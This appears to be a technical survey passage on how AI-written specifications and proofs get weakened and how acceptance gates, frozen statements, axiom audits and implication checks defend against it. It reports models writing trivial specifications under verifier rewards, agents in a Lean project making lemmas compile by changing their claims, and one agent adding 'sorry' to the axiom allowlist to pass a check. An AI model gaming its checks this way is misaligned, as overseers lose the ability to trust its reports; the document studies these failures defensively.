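| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 | 6 |

Overall, 185 of 1,730 valid specifications (about 11%) accepted the fault. The low rate for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring because the verifier also rejected about two thirds of the valid specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for correct programs, and a rejection often means only that the proof failed. Across the three models, the verifier accepted 277 correct programs and 185 faulty ones, so 40% of the accepted programs were wrong. The benchmark contains almost two faulty programs for every correct one, so the share of wrong programs among those accepted would be lower where most code is correct.

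In most of the false acceptances, the specification described the faulty program's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. The split in the table is approximate, since Wang and colleagues based it on test runs that agreed only moderately with human judgement. Checks for thin specifications are poorly suited to this error, because a specification that copies a fault may still permit exactly one output for every input and kill every mutant that changes the program's behaviour. There is also no earlier version to compare it with.

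Wang and colleagues also tried a workflow in which the model revises its specification after seeing the verifier's response. A second language model decides when to stop, and it may stop even if verification has failed. Across all three models, the revisions raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 680 to 799. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from 256 to 251 after a peak in the first round. Wang and colleagues suggest that further revision can move a specification towards the faulty code. A failed proof encourages this, because the error disappears if the specification matches the fault.

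### How training seeks out thin specifications

Tan's method learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so a task contributes little when all the attempts score the same. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, if each of K attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance of getting both passes and failures is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose K is 8, as in Tan's first experiment, and the model properly solves a task once in a thousand attempts. Only 0.8% of the groups for that task will contain both a pass and a failure. For a task whose contract is so weak that one guess in ten satisfies it, the figure is 57%. Early in training, the model therefore learns from the second task about 70 times as often as from the first. A few weak contracts can have a large influence on what the model learns, even without any intention to cheat.

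Rewarding a model for passing a verifier encourages weak specifications more directly when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. When the reward depended on verification alone, a model produced weak specifications that passed trivially. *Re:Form* addressed this with a reward based on implication checks against a reference specification.

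*SpecRL* (2026) explains that models have an incentive to write trivial specifications, because one that verifies can outscore a serious attempt that does not. Its training gives zero reward to postconditions such as "true" and preconditions such as "false". A rule against these obvious cases would not catch a weak postcondition such as "result ≥ 0", but *SpecRL* also rewards specifications for rejecting wrong outputs, much as Post2Exe does.

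The training method in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* removes the incentive to edit a specification. An incomplete proof that leaves the specification unchanged scores between 0 and 1, while a program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. The method also counts the proof obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot improve its score by setting itself easier ones. Neither measure would have helped with the cowbell task, where the contract was unchanged, and the same limitation applies to proof agents working from frozen theorem statements.

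An acceptance gate can create similar pressure without any training. Suppose a gate misses 1% of the proposals that exploit or introduce a thin specification. If a self-modifier makes one such proposal, it has a 1% chance of getting through. If it makes 100 and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

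## Proof agents that may not change the theorem

The most direct way to stop an agent from weakening a theorem is to disregard everything it writes except the proof. By 2026 this had become the common defence in projects where agents write proofs. It usually has three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the project records the theorem statement.
2. After the agent stops, a program compares the statement with the recorded one, or pastes the agent's proof into a clean copy of the project that still has the original statement.
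3. The proof checker runs again and lists every axiom the proof depends on. The program rejects the proof if the list contains anything unexpected.

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An agent that could add axioms could assume the theorem, so freezing the statement achieves little unless the proof's axioms are also checked. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. Lean treats any proof left unfinished with "sorry" as depending on a special axiom, so listing a proof's axioms also reveals gaps.

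*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel et al., 2026) measured the effect of a final audit. Its agents write distributed data stores together with proofs in Rocq, another proof checker, and may not alter the specifications. A script then checks that each finished proof has no gaps, is not trivial and covers the expected interface. With the script, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof and one never finished. Without it, only 7 were genuine, 9 still contained gaps or axioms, and 5 were vacuous. The ban on altering specifications was separate from the script and evidently did not prevent these failures on its own.

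### Restoring everything except the proof

*Vero*, released in August 2026, applies this defence to whole repositories. It contains 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications, translated from real software, mostly in Python. In one mode, the agent proves that existing code meets the specifications. In the other, it writes both the code and the proofs. Each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so the same text applies to the original code and to whatever the agent writes. In a small banking example, one specification requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero.

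The agent works in a full copy of the repository, where markers enclose the regions that count as its submission. The grader pastes only those regions into a fresh copy, which discards any changes the agent made elsewhere. According to *Vero*, this rules out weakening a specification, redefining a helper, relaxing a type signature and deleting a proof obligation. That covers all four edits to the controller's specification, since Edits 1 and 2 weaken the requirement R, Edit 3 deletes it, and Edit 4 redefines the helper "halt". The grader does not have to detect these edits because the fresh copy does not contain them.

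The axiom list rejected 368 results. Most of these proofs used a Lean command that settles a finite question by running compiled code, so trusting the proof also requires trusting the compiler. In a repository for Base58, a way of writing data as text, GPT-5.5 had its results for 28 of 53 specifications rejected for this reason. One rejected claim was that converting any of the 58 values to a character and back returns the original value. This claim is true, so a rejection at this step does not mean that the theorem is false or that the agent tried to cheat.

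A third layer screens the declarations that agents add. In Lean, the meaning of a symbol such as "≤" depends on which declarations are in scope, so a new declaration can change a specification's meaning without changing its text. The grader also checks that the function in the proof is the one the compiled program runs.

Under these rules, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories when it wrote both code and proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the hardest ones needed shared lemmas that it did not find. Newer models have done much better on smaller programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 of the paper's theorems, under a check that the statement and the generated Lean around it stay byte-for-byte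 identical. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design for Rocq and rejects any proof that changes the target statement, skips a step or adds axioms.

### Mistakes that freezing preserves

If the original statement is wrong, freezing it keeps the mistake. *Vero* therefore lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, that several specifications contradict one another, or that the supplied code violates them. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But the mechanism only finds specifications that are too strong. No such proof exists for one that is too weak, because it is easy to satisfy, and *Vero* acknowledges that the mechanism cannot show that specifications are correct or complete.

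None of the specifications covered speed, and some agents took advantage of this. In five runs across three repositories, they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The new programs were correct, and the agents proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

The statement may also have become weaker before anyone froze it, for example in translation. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate 1,007 contracts from the VeriContest benchmark for their own verifier. They tested 658 of them on the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs. Of the 349 they could not test this way, they report reviewing 169 individually, as well as a sample of 40 from another 178. They found no weakened contract, but for more than a hundred they report neither a test nor an individual review.

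### Replacing the goal

A translation can look right and still be empty. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe such a case from their Lean version of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a standard reference work. Entry 7.13.5 concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant, where both the real and the imaginary part are positive. It arranges them in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for where they lie. The Lean version made two assumptions about a sequence of zeros z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on:

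- The sequence contains every zero in the first quadrant.
- The real parts strictly increase along the sequence.

Ordering by real part instead of absolute value looks like a small slip, but no sequence can satisfy both assumptions:

1. Far from the origin, there are zeros that lie arbitrarily close to the real axis, so their imaginary parts are arbitrarily small.
2. The zeros are symmetric about the diagonal. If x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix.
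3. Some zeros therefore have arbitrarily small real parts, and at least one has a smaller real part than z₀.
4. By the first assumption, that zero is in the sequence. By the second, nothing in the sequence has a smaller real part than z₀.

The theorem was therefore true but applied to nothing. One language model compared the Lean statement with the source and judged it faithful. A second model translated the Lean back into English, and a judge found the translation faithful too. The proof compiled, and every existing method that Mei and Douglas tested for comparison accepted the statement.

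A review of the proof exposed the contradiction, which led Mei and Douglas to add a check that detects it. The check replaces the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, an opaque proposition with no known properties, and reruns the proof in Lean. Normally the proof fails, because it was written for a particular conclusion. If it still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, and anything follows from a contradiction.

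This is close to IBM's vacuity check, which would turn a theorem of the form "H implies C" into "H implies false", meaning that the hypotheses contradict each other. Replacing C with an opaque proposition is logically equivalent, because an argument that works for an opaque proposition works for any proposition, including false, and if H implies false, it implies everything else. However, a model checker determines whether the stricter formula holds, while Lean only tries one existing proof. If the hypotheses contradict each other but that proof never uses the contradiction, the proof fails and the check misses the contradiction.

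Whether VacQ catches Edit 1 depends on the proof, while IBM's check flags the edit either way. As a Lean theorem about the original controller, Edit 1 has the hypotheses "stop" and "fault" and the conclusion that the controller halts at the next step. The old proof of R still works, because it uses "stop" and ignores "fault", but it breaks when VacQ replaces the conclusion, so VacQ raises no alarm. VacQ would raise one for a proof that started by showing that the fault flag never goes up.

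Mei and Douglas combine this check with the language-model judges and a numerical test. On 471 statements from their DLMF project, 4.8% of those that passed all the checks were wrong, compared with 15.7% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted on its own. But the combination also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements. On three outside datasets, the vacuity component raised 39 alarms, of which 21 were false. Two of those datasets lack the finished proofs that goal replacement needs, so there the component could only test whether a trivial proof method was enough. The evidence for goal replacement therefore comes largely from the DLMF entry that prompted it.

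The numerical test evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. Mei and Douglas warn that a Lean statement often covers a narrower domain than its source, which makes it weaker by the definitions used here. The test cannot detect this because its sample points come from the narrower domain, where the equation holds. A check for contradictory hypotheses can miss it too, since a narrower domain need not create a contradiction. That leaves only the language models to detect the missing cases.

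### Statements that agents write themselves

In a long proof, agents must also write hundreds of intermediate lemmas, which nobody can freeze in advance. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) records in detail what can go wrong. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about how much a questioner can verify by interrogating two parties who share quantum entanglement. Agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove one of its main components, while people set the goals and settled disagreements with the published paper.

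On 29 April, the only proof still marked as unfinished was that of the main theorem. But 114 of the project's 283 target statements were not yet in order. Agents had made some lemmas compile by changing what they claimed:

- A lemma that was supposed to construct an object assumed that the object existed.
- Another was supposed to find projections (a kind of matrix) close to a given measurement. The Lean version accepted a projection on an unrelated one-dimensional space.
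- The paper proves that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. A draft defined the sum as that expression, so there was nothing left to prove.

The record also mentions weakened conclusions and side conditions. Such changes do not appear in an axiom list, because an added hypothesis is not an axiom. The team introduced five checks, each in response to an earlier incident.

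| Introduced in 2026 | Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Axiom audit | Dependence on unfinished proofs or extra axioms |
| 26 April | Hypothesis scanner | Hypotheses that resemble the conclusion |
| 9 May | Review of helper structures | Bundles of unproved facts that no theorem constructs or uses |
| 11 May | Proof-debt scanner | Names such as "Bridge" or "Package", which agents gave to unproved steps |
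| 20 May | Blueprint audit | Results marked complete despite such names or a note that the Lean version is unfaithful |

The team later ran the proof-debt scanner on older versions of the project. It flagged 63 statements on 6 May and none from 11 May onwards. One missing step remained open until 19 May, however, so a count of zero did not mean that agents had proved them all. Restoring the intended statements during May raised the number of proofs marked as unfinished from one to ten, which more accurately reflected the remaining work.

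Detection was sometimes slow. The sum defined as its own answer went unnoticed for 29 days, and 31 days passed before anyone filed an issue about one version of the assumed conclusion. An automated reviewer spotted the unrelated projection at once but could not block the change. Once the scanners could block changes, only seven of 4,113 runs over about two months failed because of a check. Most defects were found earlier, in review or while agents were still working on the proofs. Some were found because a later lemma could not use an earlier one, which is the same protection that callers give to internal contracts. The unrelated projection, for instance, was useless to the next stage of the proof.

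No later lemma depended on the main theorem, so people had to judge its statement. An author of the published paper and the rest of the team read the theorem and its definitions down to Lean's primitives. Lu and colleagues also exported the statement, with every definition it depends on, to a single file that imports only Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A comparison tool confirmed that the full project proves exactly that statement.

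The published statement was false in a corner case, so freezing it would have been a mistake. It allowed the parameters k and d to be zero, which makes the permitted error zero. Since d limits the degree of a polynomial, a constant would then have to match the players' answers exactly, which is impossible if they answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. The corrected theorem requires k to be positive and replaces k ≥ md with k ≥ 400md, where m is the number of variables. Both changes weaken the theorem, and people approved them after seeing why the proof failed.

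Agents could also edit the list of permitted axioms. On 20 May, an agent repairing a failed build added "sorry" to the list for two theorems so that the check would pass. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, before it reached the main version, and the team recorded no other case. Reviewers' instructions were better protected because each review loaded them from the protected main version, so a proposed change to them could not affect its own review. At an acceptance gate, the axiom list should likewise be in the trusted base, so that a proposed change cannot loosen the check applied to it.

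### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but conditions were unusually favourable because the hypothesis takes only one sentence to state: every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

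*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, along with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Because the theory around the statement had already supported other work, people had more chances to notice a bad definition. Mathematicians have also computed many non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, so the statement's hypotheses can all hold at once, unlike those in the DLMF entry.

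The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day on the basis of four criteria:

1. The statement is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers wrote a file that isolates the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
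4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some written independently in different programming languages.

Because the file in the third step imports only Mathlib, nothing in the 17 million lines can affect what its statement means, but a change to Mathlib could. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical, and also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

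People can rely on such a long proof without reading it because programs can check every step, so its length mainly adds computing time. People still have to judge whether the short statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they need only the statement and the definitions behind it. They do not need to know whether the lemmas in between are meaningful, because a vacuous lemma wastes effort, as it did in the MIP\* = RE project, but cannot help to prove a false theorem.

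Other people had written and vetted this statement before the proof appeared, and nobody had a reason to revise it. Few specifications of working systems have these advantages. A controller's requirements, for example, are usually specific to one machine and change with it.

### Unchanged text with a changed definition

A program that compares only the old and new text of R would miss Edit 4, which changes just the definition of "halt". It would catch Edits 1 and 2, which change the text, and Edit 3, which removes it.

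To catch Edit 4, the comparison must include every definition that R depends on. R mentions "stop" and "halt", and "halt" refers to "mode" and "stopped". A gate can restore all of these from a protected copy, as *Vero* does, which undoes Edit 4. Alternatively, it can export them to one file with R and compare that file with the previous version, as in the MIP\* = RE project. Edit 4 then shows up as a changed line. Neither method requires working out whether adding "or mode = paused" makes R weaker. The comparison would also flag harmless changes, such as renaming a mode.

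In mathematics, the chain of definitions ends with Lean's primitives, whereas for R it ends at "mode", a variable that the controller's program sets. Keeping the definition of "halt" fixed guarantees that the mode must be "stopped", but whether the machine then stands still depends on how the program drives the motor. To cover the machine's motion, the specification would have to refer to the motor's state through a part of the model that the program cannot redefine.

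## Controllers that relax their own requirements

A frozen specification does not suit a system whose requirements may need to change while it runs, as can happen with self-adaptive systems. These systems adjust their behaviour at run time to keep meeting their requirements as their environment changes (*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, 2026). They typically keep the goals their designers gave them (Robol and Giorgini, *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, 2026). But a storm or a broken sensor can leave a system unable to meet all its requirements at once. It may then do better with a weaker requirement it can meet than with a stronger one it is bound to violate.

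### Deciding in advance what may give way

*RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) proposed a language for writing requirements that a system may relax. Engineers separate these from invariants, which the system must always meet. In one example, an office synchronises the contacts on Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes after that. A network failure could make this impossible, so the engineer instead requires synchronisation to start "as early as possible" after Alice enters and recur "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. The engineer also lists the sensors that the system can use to work out where Alice is and how often synchronisation happens.

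These phrases have a formal meaning in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "Roughly two", for instance, might be fully true of 2.0, half true of 1.75 and false of anything below 1.5 or above 2.5. The requirement still states the 30 minutes as a target, so the system can return to it. The relaxed version would be hard to use in an acceptance gate, because if the office synchronises only every two hours, a checker cannot determine from the requirement alone whether the network allowed anything better.

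### A drone that has to deliver and to land

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system can calculate how much to weaken its own requirements. In one example, a drone carries a donated organ to a hospital. One software component keeps it flying fast enough to arrive on time, and another makes it land once the battery falls below 40%. If turbulence drains the battery early, both components issue commands that affect where the drone goes next, which the system treats as a conflict. The usual remedy is a fixed priority list, which makes the drone obey one component and ignore the other entirely.

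Chu and colleagues instead let the drone weaken its requirements, within limits that engineers set beforehand. The drone could lower the landing threshold to 20% but no further, and it could not weaken the delivery requirement at all.

The system looks for the smallest sufficient weakening, and measures each weakening by how much it increases robustness, the margin by which a flight meets a requirement. Robustness is negative if the flight violates the requirement. Suppose a drone must stay above 5 metres for three readings, and the readings are 6, 3 and 5.5. The lowest reading is 2 metres too low, so the robustness is −2. If the requirement covered only the first reading, the robustness would be 1. The degree of this weakening is the difference, 3.

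When a conflict arises, the system in effect does the following:

1. It uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over the next few steps.
2. For each sequence, it looks for thresholds and time limits, between the original values and the engineers' limits, at which the predicted flight meets both requirements.
3. It chooses the actions and values with the smallest total degree of weakening, measured from the original requirements.
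4. It carries out those actions. If no combination works, it falls back on one component's command.

An off-the-shelf optimiser solves the search as a single mixed-integer linear program, in which the constraints are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers.

Chu and colleagues tested this in simulation on the delivery drone and on a surveillance drone that had to avoid both a pursuer and the edge of its territory. They generated 25 random scenarios for each drone and ran each scenario twice with weakening and twice with a priority list. On average, weakening came closer to satisfying the original requirements. The delivery drone's average satisfaction score was negative under both methods, because landing and flying on are too different to combine well.

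The engineers' limits did not always hold, because the surveillance drone sometimes could no longer avoid the boundary. In the worst run with weakening, its boundary requirement had a robustness of −22.26, compared with −46.26 in the worst run with a priority list. Chu and colleagues still recommend a priority list if one requirement is critical. The calculation took about 0.28 seconds on average, within the controller's half-second cycle.

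The degree of weakening depends on the predicted flight. If the three altitude readings were all 6 metres, dropping the last two from the requirement would have degree zero, although the new requirement would let the drone hit the ground after the first reading. This matters little if the weakening is brief, but would be more worrying if it were permanent. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also restores the original requirement. The paper's underwater vehicle normally has 5 seconds to regain sight of a pipeline. The system may extend this to 15 seconds in murky water, and it restores the 5-second limit when the water clears.

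### The implication check

Each of these relaxations would fail an implication check, which requires a proof that the new specification implies the old one. In terms of behaviours, the condition is

L(new) ⊆ L(old).

This is the inclusion from ordinary verification, with the new specification in place of the system. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, describe the standard procedure for temporal formulas:

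1. Form the formula "new and not old".
2. Build an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy this formula.
3. Search for a run that the automaton accepts. If there is none, the implication holds. Otherwise, the run is a counterexample, a behaviour that only the new specification permits.

All four edits to the controller's specification fail. In the counterexamples below, the only stop signal arrives at step 1, while the machine is running and the fault flag is not set.

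| Edit | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add a dead condition | running | running |
| 2. Loosen the deadline | running | stopped |
| 3. Delete R | running | running |
| 4. Redefine "halt" | paused | paused |

Every run satisfies the edited specification and violates R at step 2, where the mode should be "stopped". For Edit 4, the gate must first replace "halt" with its old definition on one side of the comparison and its new definition on the other. If it treats "halt" as a single signal, it compares R with itself and reports no problem.

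Unlike a comparison of the definitions' text, an implication check flags only changes that weaken a requirement. It must cover the whole specification, because the same change can strengthen one requirement and weaken another. For example, narrowing "halt" to mean that the machine is stopped and its brake is on strengthens R, but it weakens a requirement that a warning lamp be on whenever the machine is halted.

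The check does not take the program as input, so a self-modifier cannot hide a weaker requirement by changing the program at the same time, as it could with a vacuity check. The result also does not depend on whether somebody thought of the right mutant. The disadvantage is that the check rejects Edit 1 even if the program will never make use of it.

The computation needed to compare two formulas depends on their length, not on the size of the system. In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton is exponential in that length. Checking implication in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required need only grow polynomially with the length of the formulas, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. This is no obstacle for formulas as short as R. The largest example that Cavezza and colleagues tried was a bus protocol with 55 on/off variables, which produced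 12,403 pairs of formulas. They compared only a small fraction of the pairs in fifteen hours, so the average comparison must have taken well over four seconds. A gate would need only one or two comparisons per change.

### Preconditions and assumptions

The two-part check for contracts described earlier protects existing callers. It requires the old precondition to imply the new one, and the new postcondition to imply the old one on inputs that the old contract covered. Suppose a new version of the maximum method also accepts an empty list, for which it returns 0. Zero is not in the empty list, so the new postcondition does not imply the old one for that input. But the old contract did not allow callers to pass an empty list, so the change breaks no existing caller. A gate that ignored the old precondition would reject this improvement.

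A controller's assumptions about its environment are similar to preconditions. If the environment breaks an assumption, the specification no longer requires anything of the controller. In *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (2023), Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues repair the specification by weakening the assumptions until they allow what happened, and they weaken the controller's goals only if necessary. In almost all their benchmarks, this produced a specification that a controller could meet. Weakening an assumption strengthens the specification as a whole, just as a looser precondition strengthens a contract, so a strict gate can allow assumptions to be weakened at run time.

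The check is less reliable when a repair also changes the goals. Georgescu and colleagues discuss one repair by this method, for an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared bus. The original specification assumed that nobody would lock the bus, but also prohibited access while it was locked. After a lock occurred, the repair deleted both the assumption and the prohibition.

An implication check on the whole specification would still pass, because the old specification guaranteed behavior only in runs without a lock, and the prohibition had no effect in those runs. A gate would detect the missing guarantee only if it compared the guarantees separately. A better repair in this case keeps every guarantee and assumes only that the bus always becomes unlocked again.

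Comparing guarantees separately would also block sensible repairs. Georgescu and colleagues describe a mine pump that must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumed that high water and methane would never occur together, but they did. Deleting one requirement leaves the pump always on, and deleting the other leaves it always off. A more careful repair makes the pump run when the water is high and there is no methane. This change has the same form as Edit 1 and weakens the guarantees taken alone, but the whole specification still implies the old one because the old assumption ruled out methane when the water was high.

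So whole-specification checks pass both the lost prohibition and the careful pump repair, and separate checks reject both. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a lock and an explosion mean to people. Georgescu and colleagues likewise note that the formulas give no reason to prefer one of the two pump requirements to the other. Their method preserved more than simple deletion did in all five of their case studies, but for the mine pump it had to examine more than 4,500 candidate specifications, and they consider it too slow to use while a system is running.

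### Small concessions that add up

Implication is transitive, so if every accepted specification implies the one before it, the latest implies the original. A strict gate can therefore compare each version only with its predecessor and still preserve every earlier requirement.

A gate that tolerates small losses does not have this property. Let D(k) be the requirement that the controller halts within k steps of every stop signal, so that D(1) has the same deadline as R. Suppose the gate allows each change to extend the deadline by one step. It accepts D(2) in place of D(1), then D(3) in place of D(2), and so on. After 100 changes, the deadline is 101 steps. If a step lasts 10 milliseconds, the deadline has grown from 10 milliseconds to about one second.

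The gate can expose this by also comparing each version with the original. With the same tolerance of one step, D(2) passes and D(3) fails. The gate still needs to compare each version with the previous one, because the specification may have become stronger since the original. If people had added a rule that the machine must wait for a person before restarting, a gate that compared versions only with the original would let a self-modifier remove that rule. The original must also be in the trusted base, or a self-modifier could change it.

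The drone avoids this kind of drift because it measures every weakening from the original requirement and the engineers' 20% limit stays fixed. Repeated conflicts therefore cannot lower the threshold further than a single conflict could.

Georgescu and colleagues point out that drift can also occur without any tolerance. Suppose that two ways of weakening an assumption would both explain a surprising event and preserve every guarantee. The system chooses one, and a later event contradicts it. If the system now weakens the chosen version further, it may have to give up a guarantee, even though the other weakened version would have covered both events. Starting again from the original specification and considering both events together would make the better option available again.

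### Where a strict gate fails

A strict gate would have kept the drone's landing threshold at 40% and the underwater vehicle's limit at 5 seconds, whatever the conditions. One compromise, which the drone's limits follow, is to require every new version of the specification to imply a fixed minimum rather than the previous version. But this gate would let a self-modifier weaken its specification to the minimum immediately and keep it there, so the gate also needs a rule for when to restore the original requirements.

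The check also depends on the axioms available to the prover. If they contradict one another, every implication is provable, including the one from "true" to R. A false axiom can also make the check pass without causing a contradiction. For example, a self-modifier could add the axiom that the fault flag is up whenever a stop signal arrives. The condition in Edit 1 would then cover every stop signal, so the edited requirement would imply R and the check would pass, even though the flag never goes up. Searching the axioms for contradictions would not detect this. The gate needs a protected list of permitted axioms, as in the proof projects, and the list has to include any assumptions about the machine.

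A redesign may also change the vocabulary. For example, a new controller might have no variable called "mode" and work directly with the motor's torque and the brake. R would then refer to a variable that does not exist, so somebody must translate "stopped" before the gate can compare anything. "The torque is zero" allows the machine to coast, while "the torque is zero and the brake is on" may be impossible for a machine that has to stop gently. The prover can work with either translation but cannot choose between them. If the self-modifier supplies the translation, it can use that translation to repeat Edit 4.

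### Measuring how much weaker

An implication check gives a yes or no answer, and it cannot rank two formulas if neither implies the other. Cavezza and colleagues proposed a numerical measure for GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that engineers use to generate controllers automatically. For requirements that a finite run can violate, the measure is based on how quickly the number of permitted runs grows with their length. If this number grows like λⁿ for runs of n steps, and the signals can take r combinations of values at each step, then

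weakness = log λ ÷ log r.

A requirement that permits everything scores 1. One of their examples has three on/off signals, a, b and c, so r is 8. G(a and b) permits two combinations at each step and scores 1/3, while G c permits four and scores 2/3. Neither formula implies the other, but G c is less restrictive.

For the controller, "stop" and "fault" have two values each and "mode" has three, so r is 12. R restricts the mode at one step based on the signals at the previous step. It rules out four of the 12 combinations of stop, fault and next mode, those in which a stop signal is followed by "running" or "paused".

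| Requirement | λ | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| R | 8 | 0.84 |
| Edit 1 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Edit 4 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Edit 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Edit 3 | 12 | 1 |

Edit 2 scores the same as having no requirement, because no finite run can violate it. Cavezza and colleagues handle such cases by adding a second number, which measures the set of infinite runs that the "eventually" part excludes. Edit 2 does not quite have the form they treat, but if the second number were extended to it, the value would be 0.84, the measure of the runs in which the machine never stops after some signal. Edit 3 excludes no runs.

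Implication could rank 64% of the pairs of formulas on one version of the bus protocol and 69% on the other, compared with 89% and 79% for the measure. The measure also needs one calculation per formula instead of one per pair, which saves time when comparing many formulas.

A gate can treat a rise in the first number as proof that the new specification allows behavior the old one ruled out, since a formula never scores higher than one it implies. But a specification can also weaken without a rise. Cavezza and colleagues give the example of G p and G(p implies X p). The second formula is strictly weaker, because it only requires p to stay true once it has become true, yet both score 0.

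The size of a rise is harder to interpret. Georgescu and colleagues object that nobody has shown that a later, three-part version of the measure reflects how much a specification has been weakened. The controller example raises the same doubt. Edits 1 and 4 score the same because the measure weights every combination of signals equally, including those in which the fault flag is up. The flag never goes up in the actual program, so Edit 1 lets the controller ignore every stop signal, while Edit 4 still makes it pause.

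The measure is also poorly suited to setting a tolerance for deadline changes. Counting only "stop" and "halt", the score is 0.79 for a deadline of one step, 0.92 for two steps and 0.9998 for ten. A gate that tolerated a rise of 0.001 would block an extension from one step to two, but it would let a self-modifier replace a ten-step deadline with "eventually".

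## The Gödel machine and its editable goal

An implication check compares two specifications but doesn't cover what the system will do with any freedom it gains. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, evaluates the consequences of a change. It can change its goal along with the rest of its code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile by its current goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out the design in detail. Later systems inspired by the Gödel machine generally rely on weaker evidence than proof, such as the statistical certificates in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

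### What the machine starts with

The machine begins with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the machine's software together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. It reasons from axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each action costs
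- what the designers know about how the environment reacts
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including the software itself
- the utility function, which defines the goal

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. These programs can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory currently contains, so they cannot add an invalid step.

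A typical utility function is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and T is the last step of the machine's lifetime. E_μ is the expected value when the environment reacts according to the probability distribution μ. So u is the expected total reward from now on. Designers can choose any other goal they can state formally, such as worst-case reward.

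### Switching now or searching on

The searcher stores a candidate program in a variable called switchprog and tries to prove the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The time t₁ is a step in the near future, which leaves the machine time to check the proof and act on it. Switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = b) means the memory at t₁, except that this bit has the value b. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, the present software keeps searching. The theorem therefore states that switching at t₁ is worth more than continuing to search.

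The right-hand side includes every better program that the searcher might still find, so the machine will not take a small gain now if it can expect to do better by waiting. The left-hand side covers everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites. This would help against the gradual loosening in the last section, where a deadline grew by one step at a time. If the first extension would lead to 99 more, the machine would count the harm from all of them when evaluating the first.

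Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine switches as soon as it can prove that a change does no harm.

### What the machine may rewrite

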